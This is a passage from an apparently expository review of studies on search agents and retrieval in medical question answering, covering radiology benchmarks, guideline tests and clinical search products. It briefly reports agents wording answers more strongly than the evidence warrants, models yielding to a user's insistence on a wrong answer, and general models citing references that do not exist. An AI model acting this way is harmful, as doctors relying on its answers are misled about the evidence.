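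*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested agents on 65 medical questions that need a recent source. The questions came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials of a treatment and rate how certain the results are. All the reviews were published between July and October 2026. Four open models searched PubMed and the similar database Europe PMC, and a language model graded each answer against the review the question came from. Answers failed 2.3% of the time when the agent had read the review and 29.8% of the time when it never retrieved it.

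This gap partly reflects the design, because the review was also the answer key. But when Gumus hid the reviews for 40 of the questions and left only the older literature, the agents' scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were much better at reporting a finished synthesis than at producing one from the older literature.

Agents that found the review did not always report it properly. Depending on the agent, the wording of 19% to 33% of answers didn't match the certainty of the evidence, and most of these answers were worded too strongly. For example, an agent might write that a drug reduces pain when the review concluded only that it may do so.

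### Giving an agent the right page

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, November 2026) directly tested what a better search would achieve. The study again used BrowseComp-Plus, so the questions were general, not medical. It took questions that a model had got wrong without search and ran each one with and without that wrong answer earlier in the conversation. The agents were Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, and each could search and open pages for up to 20 rounds.

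When the agents searched without help, the page with the answer appeared somewhere in the results in 31% to 44% of runs. Pagadala and colleagues then placed this page at the top of the first list of results, with its usual title and a short preview. The agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of these runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 points for Nemotron. With 50 paired runs per model, the smaller gain could be due to chance.

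In another condition, the researchers put the decisive passage directly into the prompt. Accuracy was 57 points higher than with unaided search for Qwen3.5 and 26 points higher for Nemotron. An irrelevant passage delivered the same way helped far less, so the gain came mainly from the decisive passage's content. Supplying the passage in the prompt is the condition closest to RaR, whose answering model reads a finished report and has no pages to open.

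Nemotron still failed on more than half of the questions for a reason unrelated to finding evidence. In 19 of 51 runs with the passage in its prompt from the start, it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer. When it answered in the required format, it was right 21 of 26 times.

The experiment is small, with 25 questions for one agent and 26 for the other, and the researchers relied on a language model to check the passages. In a larger comparison on 100 questions, they showed the agents 20 results per search instead of five. The agents then found 8.6 points more of the documents containing the answer, but their accuracy rose by only half a point, which is well within chance.

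Models can also use good evidence less well when the conversation already contains a wrong answer. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the answer, without search tools. Nemotron answered 73.2% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57.2% when the conversation also contained its own earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence, and to 40.3% when a user insisted on that wrong answer. The other three models lost at most two percentage points when the conversation contained their own earlier answer, but gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, often because it declined to answer. A doctor who tells such a system that the mass is certainly a clot may get a less useful report, even if the report contains good evidence.

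Agents may also tend to look for support for what they already suspect. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tracked four agents on general questions and found that they took most new search directions from their own hypotheses and few from the pages they had read. Evidence that supported the right answer appeared in an agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds of being retrieved less than a third of the time. This measure is strict, because evidence first used in the fourth round would count as unused. Still, the pattern resembles the ehrlichiosis case, where the agent's first guess determined what it searched for.

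### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also answer correctly when the search has failed. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, tried to count these cases on 59 questions about guidelines for preventive care, such as who should have a screening test. Their best system, Llama-3.1-8B with three retrieved passages per question, answered 71% correctly, compared with 35% without search. However, the passages contained the answer to only 57.6% of the questions.

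Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged whether the passages contained the answer and whether the response stuck to the passages. The questions were sorted by these two judgments.

| | Response stuck to the passages | Response did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contained the answer | 49.2% ("effective use") | 8.5% ("information blindness") |
| Passages did not contain it | 33.9% ("lucky guess") | about 8.5% ("correct rejection") |

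Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that about a third of the responses were correct-looking answers without support. The label "lucky guess" is misleading for these responses because the table shows whether a response stuck to the passages, not whether it was right. Effective uses and lucky guesses total 83.1% of responses, but only 71% of answers were correct, so some responses in these two categories must have been wrong.

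The model answered 42 of the 59 questions correctly, and the passages contained the answer to 34. Even if it got all 34 of these right, it answered at least eight others correctly without a passage that contained the answer. It could have done so on all 25 questions where the search failed.

Even this range depends on an automatic check, which counted a passage as containing the answer if the wording matched or was similar enough. The check may have missed passages that gave the answer in very different words. The standard for a correct response was generous, since an automatic measure only had to rate its meaning as close enough to the reference answer.

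DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the responses 0.84 out of 1 on average for sticking to the passages, although the passages lacked the answer to 25 of the 59 questions. A hospital that relied on this score would conclude that the system based nearly all its answers on the guidelines, but a doctor who looked up the cited passage would sometimes find no support for the answer, even when the answer was right.

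## Accuracy gains in radiology and which models get them

On the radiology questions, search has helped weak models much more than strong ones. The first evidence came from *RadioRAG* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2025), which connected six language models to Radiopaedia through a system that searched only once. It tested them on the 80 questions drawn from RSNA cases, which had no answer options at the time. Search raised the number of correct answers from 53 to 59 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 52 to 61 for Mixtral 8×7B, and both gains were statistically significant. Wind and colleagues later pointed out that Llama3-8B hardly improved.

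A human expert answered 50 of the 80 questions correctly. With search, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral did significantly better than the expert, but the two Llama 3 models and the small Mistral 7B did not. All six models are more than two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Wind and colleagues attributed the uneven gains to stopping after a single search, which led to the next study.

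### Twenty-five models and 104 questions

To see whether more searching would help, Wind and colleagues had 25 models answer the 104 questions of Benchmark-RadQA without search, with conventional retrieval (RadioRAG), and with RaR's evidence report. The models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Average accuracy was 67% without search (1,746 of 2,600 answers correct), 69% with conventional retrieval (1,789) and 75% with RaR (1,942). Compared with no search, conventional retrieval added fewer than two correct answers per model, and RaR added almost eight.

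If RaR made no difference, a gain this consistent across the models would arise by chance about once in nine million tries. This is good evidence that another model of this kind would gain on these 104 questions, but much weaker evidence about new questions, because all the models answered the same questions and read the same reports.

The evidence that RaR improves individual models is limited. Only two models answered significantly more questions correctly with RaR than without search. Ministral-8B rose from 49 correct answers to 69, and Qwen 2.5-7B rose from 57 to 74. No individual model did significantly better with RaR than with conventional retrieval.

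The test is strict enough that GPT-5's gain with RaR was not statistically significant. GPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly with RaR and 85 without it, and no answer changed from right to wrong. If each of the seven changes were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all seven going in the same direction would be 1 in 64. But one such result could easily occur by luck among 25 models, so Wind and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The corrected probability was 0.097, above the usual limit of 0.05.

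Wind and colleagues also compared groups of models by size. Both kinds of retrieval helped the seven small models. In the mid-sized group, only RaR brought a reliable gain. Mistral Large, for example, rose from 75 correct answers to 84. RaR also raised the average accuracy of four models with extra medical training from 67% to 75%, so these models still benefited from retrieved evidence.

The six largest models gained little as a group. Wind and colleagues report an improvement of less than 2% in the abstract of their preprint, but by their own counts the models gave 502 correct answers out of 624 without search and 521 with RaR, a gain of three percentage points. The results varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V3 gained ten correct answers and GPT-5 gained seven, while o3, Qwen 3-235B and GPT-4-turbo gained one or two each and DeepSeek-R1 lost two.

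### Two doubts about the comparison

The scoring may have favoured RaR slightly. Mistral Large received each response with the correct option and judged whether that option appeared in the response, "fully or as a clear part of the explanation". A model that has read an evidence report often discusses all four options before choosing one, so its response may contain the correct option even when it picks another. A lenient marker would count this as correct.

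Wind and colleagues checked by hand the marks given to several models and found no mistakes. Mistral Large also marked a quarter of the RaR answers wrong, which would be unlikely if it accepted any response that mentioned the correct answer. Such mistakes therefore probably had little effect, though any that occurred would raise RaR's score more than the zero-shot score.

The other doubt concerns the zero-shot answers. The preprint's supplement reproduces GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to the first 20 questions, and none gives a lettered option. For the woman with the fatty breast lump, the model suggested a lipoma or a fibroadenoma, neither of which was among the four options. Wind and colleagues note beside the answers that the model was given only the question text.

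GPT-3.5-turbo's zero-shot score probably didn't come from answers like these, because the zero-shot prompt in the methods section includes the options, and Farajiamiri and colleagues later analysed which option each model had chosen without search. If the score did come from such answers, part of the model's gain with RaR would come from seeing the options. The printed answers may come from an earlier run, but the preprint doesn't explain them.

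### The 65 board-style questions

RaR also raised average accuracy on the 65 Board-RadQA questions from 81% to 88%. This is better evidence of a general benefit than the tiny probability above, because the questions were new and written by different people. When Wind and colleagues analyzed each model size group separately, only the small models improved significantly.

Farajiamiri and colleagues list how many of the 169 questions each of the 25 models answered correctly. Subtracting each model's count for the first 104 gives its count for these 65. Ten models answered at least 57 of the 65 correctly without search. With the report, seven of them did worse and three scored the same. Of the other 15 models, 14 improved and one scored the same.

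The questions were probably too easy for the stronger models to show a benefit. DeepSeek-R1 already had 63 right without search, and no model had more than 62 right with the report. That would explain why they did not improve, but not why seven of them lost between one and four correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 had gained ten on the first set but lost two here, and GPT-5 also lost two. A model's result on one set is therefore a poor predictor of its result on the other.

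### A radiologist with the same reports

Wind and colleagues tested whether the reports were useful in themselves by giving them to a board-certified radiologist on their team with seven years of experience. The radiologist first answered the 104 questions without help and got 53 right (51%), then got 71 right (68%) with RaR's reports, a significant improvement. On the 65 board-style questions, the score rose from 74% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

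Without search, 17 of the 25 models did significantly better than the unaided radiologist. When the models and the radiologist both had the reports, only GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3 were significantly ahead on the 104 questions, and no model was ahead on the 65. The radiologist's low unaided score is understandable, since radiologists normally work from images and can look things up, and the test allowed neither.

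The radiologist answered 18 more questions correctly with the reports, more than twice the average model's gain. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the reports, because the radiologist always answered without help first and may have done better on a second attempt even without new information. A stronger test would have had several radiologists answer half of the questions with reports and half without, or let them search Radiopaedia themselves.

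Wind and colleagues write that the radiologist had no access to the reference answers or the models' responses during the study. Yet the same radiologist judged whether each response was correct, and the description of the study does not resolve this contradiction.

### When the report was relevant and when it was not

The radiologist also rated the 104 reports, counting a report as relevant only if it contained nothing incorrect or off topic, and 48 passed. On the questions with relevant reports, the models' average accuracy rose from about 68% to 81% with RaR, according to Wind and colleagues.

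The gain on the other 56 questions is not reported, but it can be calculated from the counts. With RaR, the number of correct answers rose from 1,746 to 1,942 over all 104 questions, and from 823 to 964 on the 48 with a relevant report. On the other 56, it therefore rose from 923 to 978 out of 1,400, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The 48 questions with a relevant report, less than half of the total, account for 141 of the 196 additional correct answers.

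The two groups of questions were about equally hard without search, with accuracies of 69% and 66%, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. But the average of 3.9 points combines sharply different results for small and larger models. The table gives the gain from RaR in percentage points, calculated from the same counts.

| Models | 48 questions with a relevant report | Other 56 questions |
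|---|---|---|
| Nine models with 8 billion parameters or fewer | +11.6 | +10.3 |
| Sixteen other models | +11.8 | +0.3 |

Small and larger models gained equally in accuracy from relevant reports. With the other reports, small models gained almost as much, while the larger ones gained three correct answers out of 896. Six of the larger models did worse on these questions than without search.

The strict definition of relevance probably explains part of this pattern. A report with three good sections and one wrong sentence counted as irrelevant, but its good sections could still give a small model information that a larger one already had. The report may also have helped small models by making them consider each diagnosis in turn, even when the evidence was poor. In either case, Wind and colleagues' conclusion that RaR is "robust to retrieval noise" fits the small models better than the larger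 ones, because the larger models on average performed about as well with poor evidence as with none.

The replication is a reason for caution about the split by relevance. The radiologist rated 48 of its 65 reports as relevant, a much higher share, perhaps because board-style questions use more standard wording. With the reports, the models answered 87.5% of these 48 questions correctly and 89.2% of the other 17. The 17 may have been easier, and Wind and colleagues do not report zero-shot scores separately for the two groups, so the gain on each is unknown.

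Models also made many errors when they had a relevant report. Wind and colleagues call these errors hallucinations and put the rate at 9.4%, but they divide by all 104 questions, including the 56 that had no relevant report. On the other 48, the models gave 236 wrong answers out of 1,200, or 20%. Without search they had given 377, so the reports removed a little over a third of the errors on these questions. Models differed widely. For example, with a relevant report, o3 was wrong on two of the 48 questions and Qwen 2.5-0.5B on 27.

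### Right answers that became wrong

A model's net gain doesn't show how many of its answers became worse. Wind and colleagues list, for each model, the questions that it got wrong without search and right with RaR. They do not list the opposite, but it follows from a simple calculation:

answers spoiled = answers fixed − (correct with RaR − correct without search).

GPT-4-turbo corrected eight wrong answers, but its total number of correct answers rose only from 79 to 80, so it must have changed seven correct answers to wrong ones. The table gives the same breakdown for ten models on the 104 questions.

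| Model | Correct, no search | Correct, conventional | Correct, RaR | Fixed by RaR | Spoiled by RaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 49 | 53 | 69 | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57 | 61 | 74 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59 | 64 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74 | 78 | 84 | 16 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 75 | 77 | 84 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79 | 79 | 80 | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 83 | 89 | 13 | 3 |
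| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 83 | 92 | 7 | 0 |
| o3 | 89 | 88 | 91 | 3 | 1 |

With RaR, the 25 models together corrected 375 of their wrong answers (44%) and spoiled 179 of their right ones (10%). In one passage of the preprint, Wind and colleagues understate the benefit by writing that RaR corrected 14.3% of the previously wrong answers. The 375 corrections are about 14% of all 2,600 answers, including those that had been right.

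RaR changed whether GPT-4-turbo was right on 15 of the 104 questions, but the model's score hardly moved, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss the effect. A doctor who had learned which kinds of question GPT-4-turbo handles well could no longer fully rely on that experience. With GPT-5, RaR made no correct answers wrong on this set, but on the 65 board-style questions it corrected three answers and made five correct ones wrong.

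*NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar balance outside medicine. On 252 everyday questions about photographs, search corrected 33 of one model's answers and made 28 correct ones wrong.

Models may spoil some answers by chance rather than because the report misled them. Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which got only 38 questions right without search, fixed 22 answers and spoiled 17 when given the reports. A model that is close to guessing will change many answers whenever its prompt changes, some for the worse. A misleading report is a more plausible cause for a strong model such as DeepSeek-R1, which spoiled eight answers. Giving the models an unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two explanations by showing how many answers change when the evidence is useless.

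### Thirty-four models and the question of strength

The study by Farajiamiri and colleagues allows a broader test of the claim that large models gain little, because it covers 34 models and all 169 questions. Only nine of the models are new evidence, since the results for the other 25 match those of the earlier study once the two question sets are combined. The newest of the nine came out in February 2026.

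The average accuracy of the nine new models rose from 79% to 85%. LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a very small model from the company Liquid AI, gained most, going from 94 correct answers to 129, one fewer than GPT-4-turbo got without search. Among the strong models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 138 to 154 (82% to 91%), the highest score of any model with the report. GPT-5.2 rose from 134 to 147 (79% to 87%). MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, rose from 133 to 147, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. Changes for the other five, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from one fewer correct answer to five more.

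Eleven of the 34 models gained significantly, and eight of these had scored below 70% without search. The table groups all the models by their score without search.

| Accuracy without search | Models | Average without search (%) | Average with the report (%) | Share of errors removed (%) | Models with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 10 | 58.5 | 72.4 | 33 | 8 |
| 70% to 80% | 11 | 77.1 | 82.9 | 26 | 2 |
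| Above 80% | 13 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 15 | 1 |

Strong models have less room to improve, but this explains only part of the pattern. Net of new errors, the report reduced errors by a third in the weakest group and by only 15% in the strongest. Articles from Radiopaedia are probably less likely to correct the errors that strong models still make. Some of these questions may omit a detail needed to answer them, as with the boy whose lung nodule could be a widened vein or a malformation.

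Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clear exception, with a large gain despite a high starting score. GPT-5.2 is a weaker exception. Without search it gave eight fewer correct answers than its predecessor GPT-5, and with the report both gave 147, so part of its gain may reflect an unusually poor result without search. It is also not certain which version Farajiamiri and colleagues tested, because they list GPT-5.2 with GPT-5's version date, August 2025, although GPT-5.2 came out in December.

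The three models that did worse with the report had the three best scores without it. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 148 to 142, Qwen3-235B from 146 to 144, and Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, from 146 to 145. None of these drops was significant. The highest scores in any group of models are usually partly due to luck, so small drops on a second test are expected.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from searching and how much from the written report. In the journal version of their study, Farajiamiri and colleagues compared answers from 15 of the models without search, with conventional retrieval and with the report. Conventional retrieval raised the average share of models with the right answer by two percentage points, which could be chance, and the report raised it by another three. They conclude that the gains come from writing up the evidence in a structured way, not from access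 to search alone.

However, RaR also runs more searches than conventional retrieval and uses newer models to prepare them, and either difference could explain the three points. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the write-up by comparing the models' accuracy when given the finished report with their accuracy when given only the raw passages that RaR found.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

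A lack of significance often means only that the test had too few questions. DeepSeek-V3 answered eight more of the 169 questions correctly with the report, a gain of almost five percentage points, but this fell well short of significance. Several of the 23 models without a significant gain may therefore benefit from the report, and small losses are just as uncertain.

Some models may have seen the public RSNA cases in training, but the board-style questions were probably new to the first 25 models. Wind and colleagues published those questions with their preprint in August 2025. Eight of the nine newer models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so their developers could have collected the questions and answers by then. If so, the measured gains for the strong newer models would be too small.

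Overlap between the questions and Radiopaedia would inflate the gain. Radiopaedia contains individual cases as well as articles, and RaR's search returned both. RaR's filters would keep a page that describes the same patient as the question, or a very similar one, and a report based on that page would nearly give away the answer. This risk is greatest for the 80 questions from the public RSNA cases and smaller for the 24 and the 65 that radiologists wrote themselves. The 65 showed nearly the same average gain, seven points against eight, so copied cases are unlikely to account for most of it.

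A subtler overlap remains between the questions and the reference site. The search for the woman's breast lump found a Radiopaedia article on oil cysts, and oil cyst was the correct answer. A site with an article on each diagnosis suits questions about recognised diagnoses, but not questions about how one hospital follows up such a lump. A gain on these question sets does not predict a gain on hospital-specific questions.

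The newest models in the panel are from February 2026, so these results do not show how the report affects later ones. The table suggests that stronger models would gain less, and in medical tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with search than without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest otherwise. The 169 questions also leave little room to measure further improvement. With the report, Gemini got only 15 wrong, so any further gain would rest on a few questions, some of which may have disputable reference answers.

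## Clinical guidelines and questions from practice

In the radiology tests, models had to reach a diagnosis with help from a general reference site. Doctors also ask what a guideline recommends, and the answer is usually in a single document they could name in advance. Retrieval has brought larger gains in some tests with such questions, in a few cases even for strong models. Nearly all the systems in these tests searched once per question, so the results show what search can do when the source is known but provide little evidence about what an agent would add.

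### A cancer guideline, with and without retrieval

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used the German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity, a 156-page document from 2021. The guideline is in the S3 class, the highest in Germany, which requires a systematic search for evidence and a formal vote among specialist societies. Specialists wrote 50 questions about it, of which 22 asked for facts, 17 for the strength of a recommendation or the evidence behind it, and 11 for a treatment decision or an assessment of a patient.

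In the first round, in autumn 2025, six systems answered every question three times, for a total of 900 answers. Two ran on GPT-5. One was a custom chatbot with the guideline as an uploaded file, and the other, ConsensusGPT, drew on the scientific literature. The other four were open models without search. Three reviewers from oral and facial surgery rated accuracy from 1 to 5. The chatbot with the guideline averaged 3.80, ConsensusGPT 3.50, and the open models between 2.54 and 2.86.

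These scores can't show how much the guideline contributed, because the two systems with search also ran on a different model from the other four. The reviewers could also guess which answers came from the chatbot, because it cited the guideline in 89% of its answers, compared with 6% to 25% for the other systems.

Vollmer and colleagues therefore ran a paired test in which five models each answered with and without the guideline. Their software cut the document into passages of about 400 tokens, searched them by keyword and by meaning, and put the five best matches into the prompt. They then deleted the citations from the answers and asked the reviewers to guess which had used the guideline, and the reviewers were right 98.5% of the time.

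A reviewer who recognises these answers may expect them to be better and mark them generously. Vollmer and colleagues therefore also had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, mark each answer against the reference answer without information about which condition produced it. The model rated accuracy and checked for false claims, defined as statements that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that contained invented details. The last column gives the accuracy gain on 25 questions that the team added later.

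| Model | Accuracy without guideline (1–5) | Accuracy with guideline | Answers with a false claim, without (%) | With (%) | Accuracy gain on 25 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36 | 4 | +1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64 | 4 | +1.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58 | 6 | +1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26 | 2 | +1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28 | 4 | +0.64 |

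On the 50 original questions, accuracy followed the same pattern as in radiology. The three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94 points, while the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance. These small gains are partly due to the scale's maximum of 5, since a model that starts at 4.18 can gain at most 0.82.

False claims, by contrast, fell steeply in every model. Overall, the number of answers containing one fell from 106 of 250 to 10. GPT-5's accuracy score hardly moved, but the share of its answers with a false claim fell from 28% to 4%. A multiple-choice test would miss this benefit because it records only the option a model picks. Shorter answers may have helped, since the average length fell from 484 words to 264 and longer answers contained more false claims. But most of the reduction remained after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

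The 25 further questions came straight from the guideline's recommendations, and on these DeepSeek-V3.2 gained as much as Mistral Small. Strong models can therefore benefit more from retrieval than they did in radiology. The benefit depends on whether the model can already recall the required information, and even a strong model may not reproduce exactly how one German guideline grades a recommendation. The guideline had been public for more than four years, so the models' training data probably included it or texts about it.

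The scores themselves are less reliable than the differences between conditions. The reviewers rated the chatbot's answers 3.80 in the first round and 4.78 in the second. They found false claims in 1.3% of Mistral Small's answers in the first round, while Claude Sonnet 5 found them in 36% of Mistral Small's answers without the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues also concede that Claude's close agreement with the reviewers can't show that Claude was unbiased, because those reviewers knew which answers had used the guideline. An answer that repeats the guideline's wording will also resemble a reference answer taken, often word for word, from the same guideline.

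According to the search logs, the first five passages contained 92% of the guideline sections needed, a figure that doesn't depend on marking answers. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct section directly, its accuracy rose from 4.44 with search to 4.96, and it made no false claims.

Missed passages probably explain only part of that difference. If the search failed completely on four of the 50 questions, those four could account for at most 16 of the 26 points that DeepSeek-V3.2 lost relative to the perfect search. The model must then have lost at least ten points on questions where the prompt contained the right passage along with others.

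Vollmer and colleagues asked each question three times to assess consistency but don't report how often the three answers agreed. Repeating the questions makes the averages steadier, but a surgeon still can't tell whether the same question would get the same recommendation if asked again.

### Stroke guidelines and a Swedish examination

In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gain with two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck and one on acute stroke. GPT-4o-mini, the model that writes RaR's reports, answered 17 of 85 questions correctly without retrieval and 49 with it. Its clearly wrong answers fell from 28 to 13. The remaining answers were inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm. The best model with retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered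 60 correctly. Vach and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, so their study can't show whether stronger models gained less.

Two specialists rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, although one had also helped write the questions. The four models with retrieval together gave 50 wrong answers, and one of the researchers traced 40 of these to the search. Some passages mixed up carotid artery surgery with the placement of a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. In other cases, the software had garbled a table or the answer was spread across several passages.

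Only eight of the 50 errors came from misreading adequate passages, for example by getting the age limit for an operation wrong. In tests by Kim and colleagues, models often failed to cite relevant passages. A guideline passage that states the recommendation directly is probably easier to use, but Vach and colleagues analysed only the wrong answers, not the more numerous inaccurate ones.

They also compared search methods on 384 questions that a language model wrote from individual passages. A keyword search returned the original passage in its first five results for 82% of the questions, compared with 78% for the best search by meaning. Questions written from a passage tend to reuse its words, which helps a keyword search, so search by meaning might do better on questions that doctors phrase themselves.

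The gain that Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) report in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* is harder to interpret. Retrieval raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52% to 66% on questions from Swedish medical examinations. But the researchers warn that they made the benchmark themselves, knew its questions and could add texts suited to them. They think the result shows that added text can help with specific questions, but not that the model understands medicine better or is safer.

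The two scores also appear to cover different sets of questions. The score with retrieval, 65.57%, corresponds to 320 correct answers out of 488. The score without retrieval, 52.15%, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 488, but it does match 279 out of the full 535. If that score covers all 535 questions, the model without retrieval could have answered between 232 and 279 of the 488 correctly, so the true gain from retrieval would be between 8 and 18 percentage points.

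Even with the tailored texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far below the strongest models in the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% and GPT-4.1 scored 86% on the full examination without retrieval. On these questions, a hospital would have gained more by choosing a better model than by adding search to a weaker one.

### Why a single complete document is easier to search

In the neurovascular study, the search had to find the right passage among 770. The search that Kim and colleagues tested covered millions of articles and found fewer than half of the facts that a good answer needed. The two studies measured success differently, but the size of the collection still matters, because among millions of articles, thousands may mention the same disease and treatment without answering the question, and any of them can rank above the useful one.

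When test questions are written from a guideline, every question has an answer in the document, whereas the research literature may not contain one. The societies that wrote the guideline have also already compared the trials, settled the disagreements and stated how strong the evidence is. A model only has to find and report their conclusion, which was much easier for Gumus's agents than drawing their own from the evidence.

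A test can make the search even easier by taking its questions from the text that the system will search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5-turbo to write 109 questions from the pages of The Heart Hub, a Canadian website for patients, with reference answers quoted from the same pages. The best search method found 93% of the relevant pages among its first seven results. Questions written this way don't test whether the search can match a patient's own words to the website's medical terms, as when a patient writes that her shoes no longer fit in the evening, which may mean that she has swelling.

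Unlike the other guideline tests, this study usefully included questions that the system should decline, either because the website didn't cover the matter or because the patient needed a professional. There were 26 of these among the 109 questions, and the system recognised them all. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5, a larger model, did well when the evidence supported a yes but had persistent trouble when the correct answer was that there was no evidence.

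Tests on one guideline also don't measure whether a system can choose the right sources. For example, if a patient with oral cancer takes a drug against bone loss and needs a tooth removed, the cancer guideline applies, and so does a separate German guideline on jaw necrosis, the death of jawbone that such drugs can cause. Vollmer and colleagues tested both guidelines and found similar gains, with an average of 1.07 points on 20 questions about the necrosis guideline. But each question concerned only one guideline, so no system had to identify that both applied to a patient or decide what to do if they disagreed.

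These tests also cannot penalise a system for following an outdated guideline. If a 2025 trial overturned a 2021 recommendation, the reference answer would still be the old one, and a system that found and reported the trial could lose marks.

### New evidence from patient records

Some questions from practice have no published study that answers them. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) collected 50 questions that doctors had asked when they wanted more evidence for a decision, or that resembled such questions. Three researchers searched the literature for each one and judged that 23 had no matching published study. These figures come from the preprint; the journal version appeared in 2025.

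The researchers compared three kinds of system. The first was general models (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) given a standard prompt. The second was OpenEvidence, a commercial search tool for doctors that retrieves medical literature and summarises it with citations. The third was ChatRWD, an agentic system from Atropos Health that analyses patient records instead of looking for published studies. It turns the question into a study design with a patient group, a treatment, a comparison treatment and an outcome. It then writes code to find matching patients in the health records of 63 million Americans, compares their outcomes statistically and summarises the result.

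Nine doctors judged whether each answer was relevant and based on good evidence, and whether it was "actionable", meaning good enough to justify or change what they did. The table gives the number of questions on which each system passed.

| System | Relevant and evidence-based, 27 questions with published studies | Relevant and evidence-based, 23 without | Actionable, 27 with published studies | Actionable, 23 without |
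|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 10 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| ChatRWD | 14 | 15 | 10 | 12 |

The general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between one and five of the 50 questions. Many of their citations didn't exist, whereas OpenEvidence invented none. A quarter of ChatGPT's references and more than 40% of those from Claude and Gemini could not be found on PubMed.

This is the clearest case in which an agent could do something that better retrieval cannot. When nobody has studied a comparison, further searches won't find a study, but an agent with access to patient records can at least attempt one. Doing so introduces new errors, because the agent can design the study wrongly. ChatRWD sometimes defined its patient groups incorrectly, for example by counting antibiotics as migraine drugs or arm operations as leg operations. Wrong study designs were the most common reason doctors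 found its answers irrelevant.

A correct definition doesn't guarantee a correct result either. Doctors choose treatments for reasons that records may not contain, so the patients on one drug may have been sicker from the start. The study measured whether doctors found the answers convincing but did not compare ChatRWD's results with those of later trials.

The choice of questions also favoured ChatRWD. Low and colleagues kept only questions that compared two treatments in defined groups of patients, the form that ChatRWD needs, and left out questions about dose, duration or route of treatment. Many of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked at Atropos Health. The doctors knew which system had written each answer. The general models are more than two years old, so their low scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

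### Clinical search products against general models

Two 2026 studies compared newer products and reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the one that favoured general models, which Eric Oermann and colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* in June. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a tool from the publisher of a widely used medical reference.

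The researchers used 500 questions from two public benchmarks, with three AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the answers in training, so the researchers added 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing their source, with three doctors rating each answer. The general models did better on both benchmarks and on the doctors' questions.

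In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported results that favoured OpenEvidence. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026 and showed pairs of answers to 149 doctors from matching specialties, without naming the systems. The table gives each system's net preference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

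| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of their direct comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and they saw little difference in the remaining 40%.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and, according to Spichak, paid the doctors, although none of the researchers works for the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the doctors who completed it had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still had an advantage among the others, but a smaller one.

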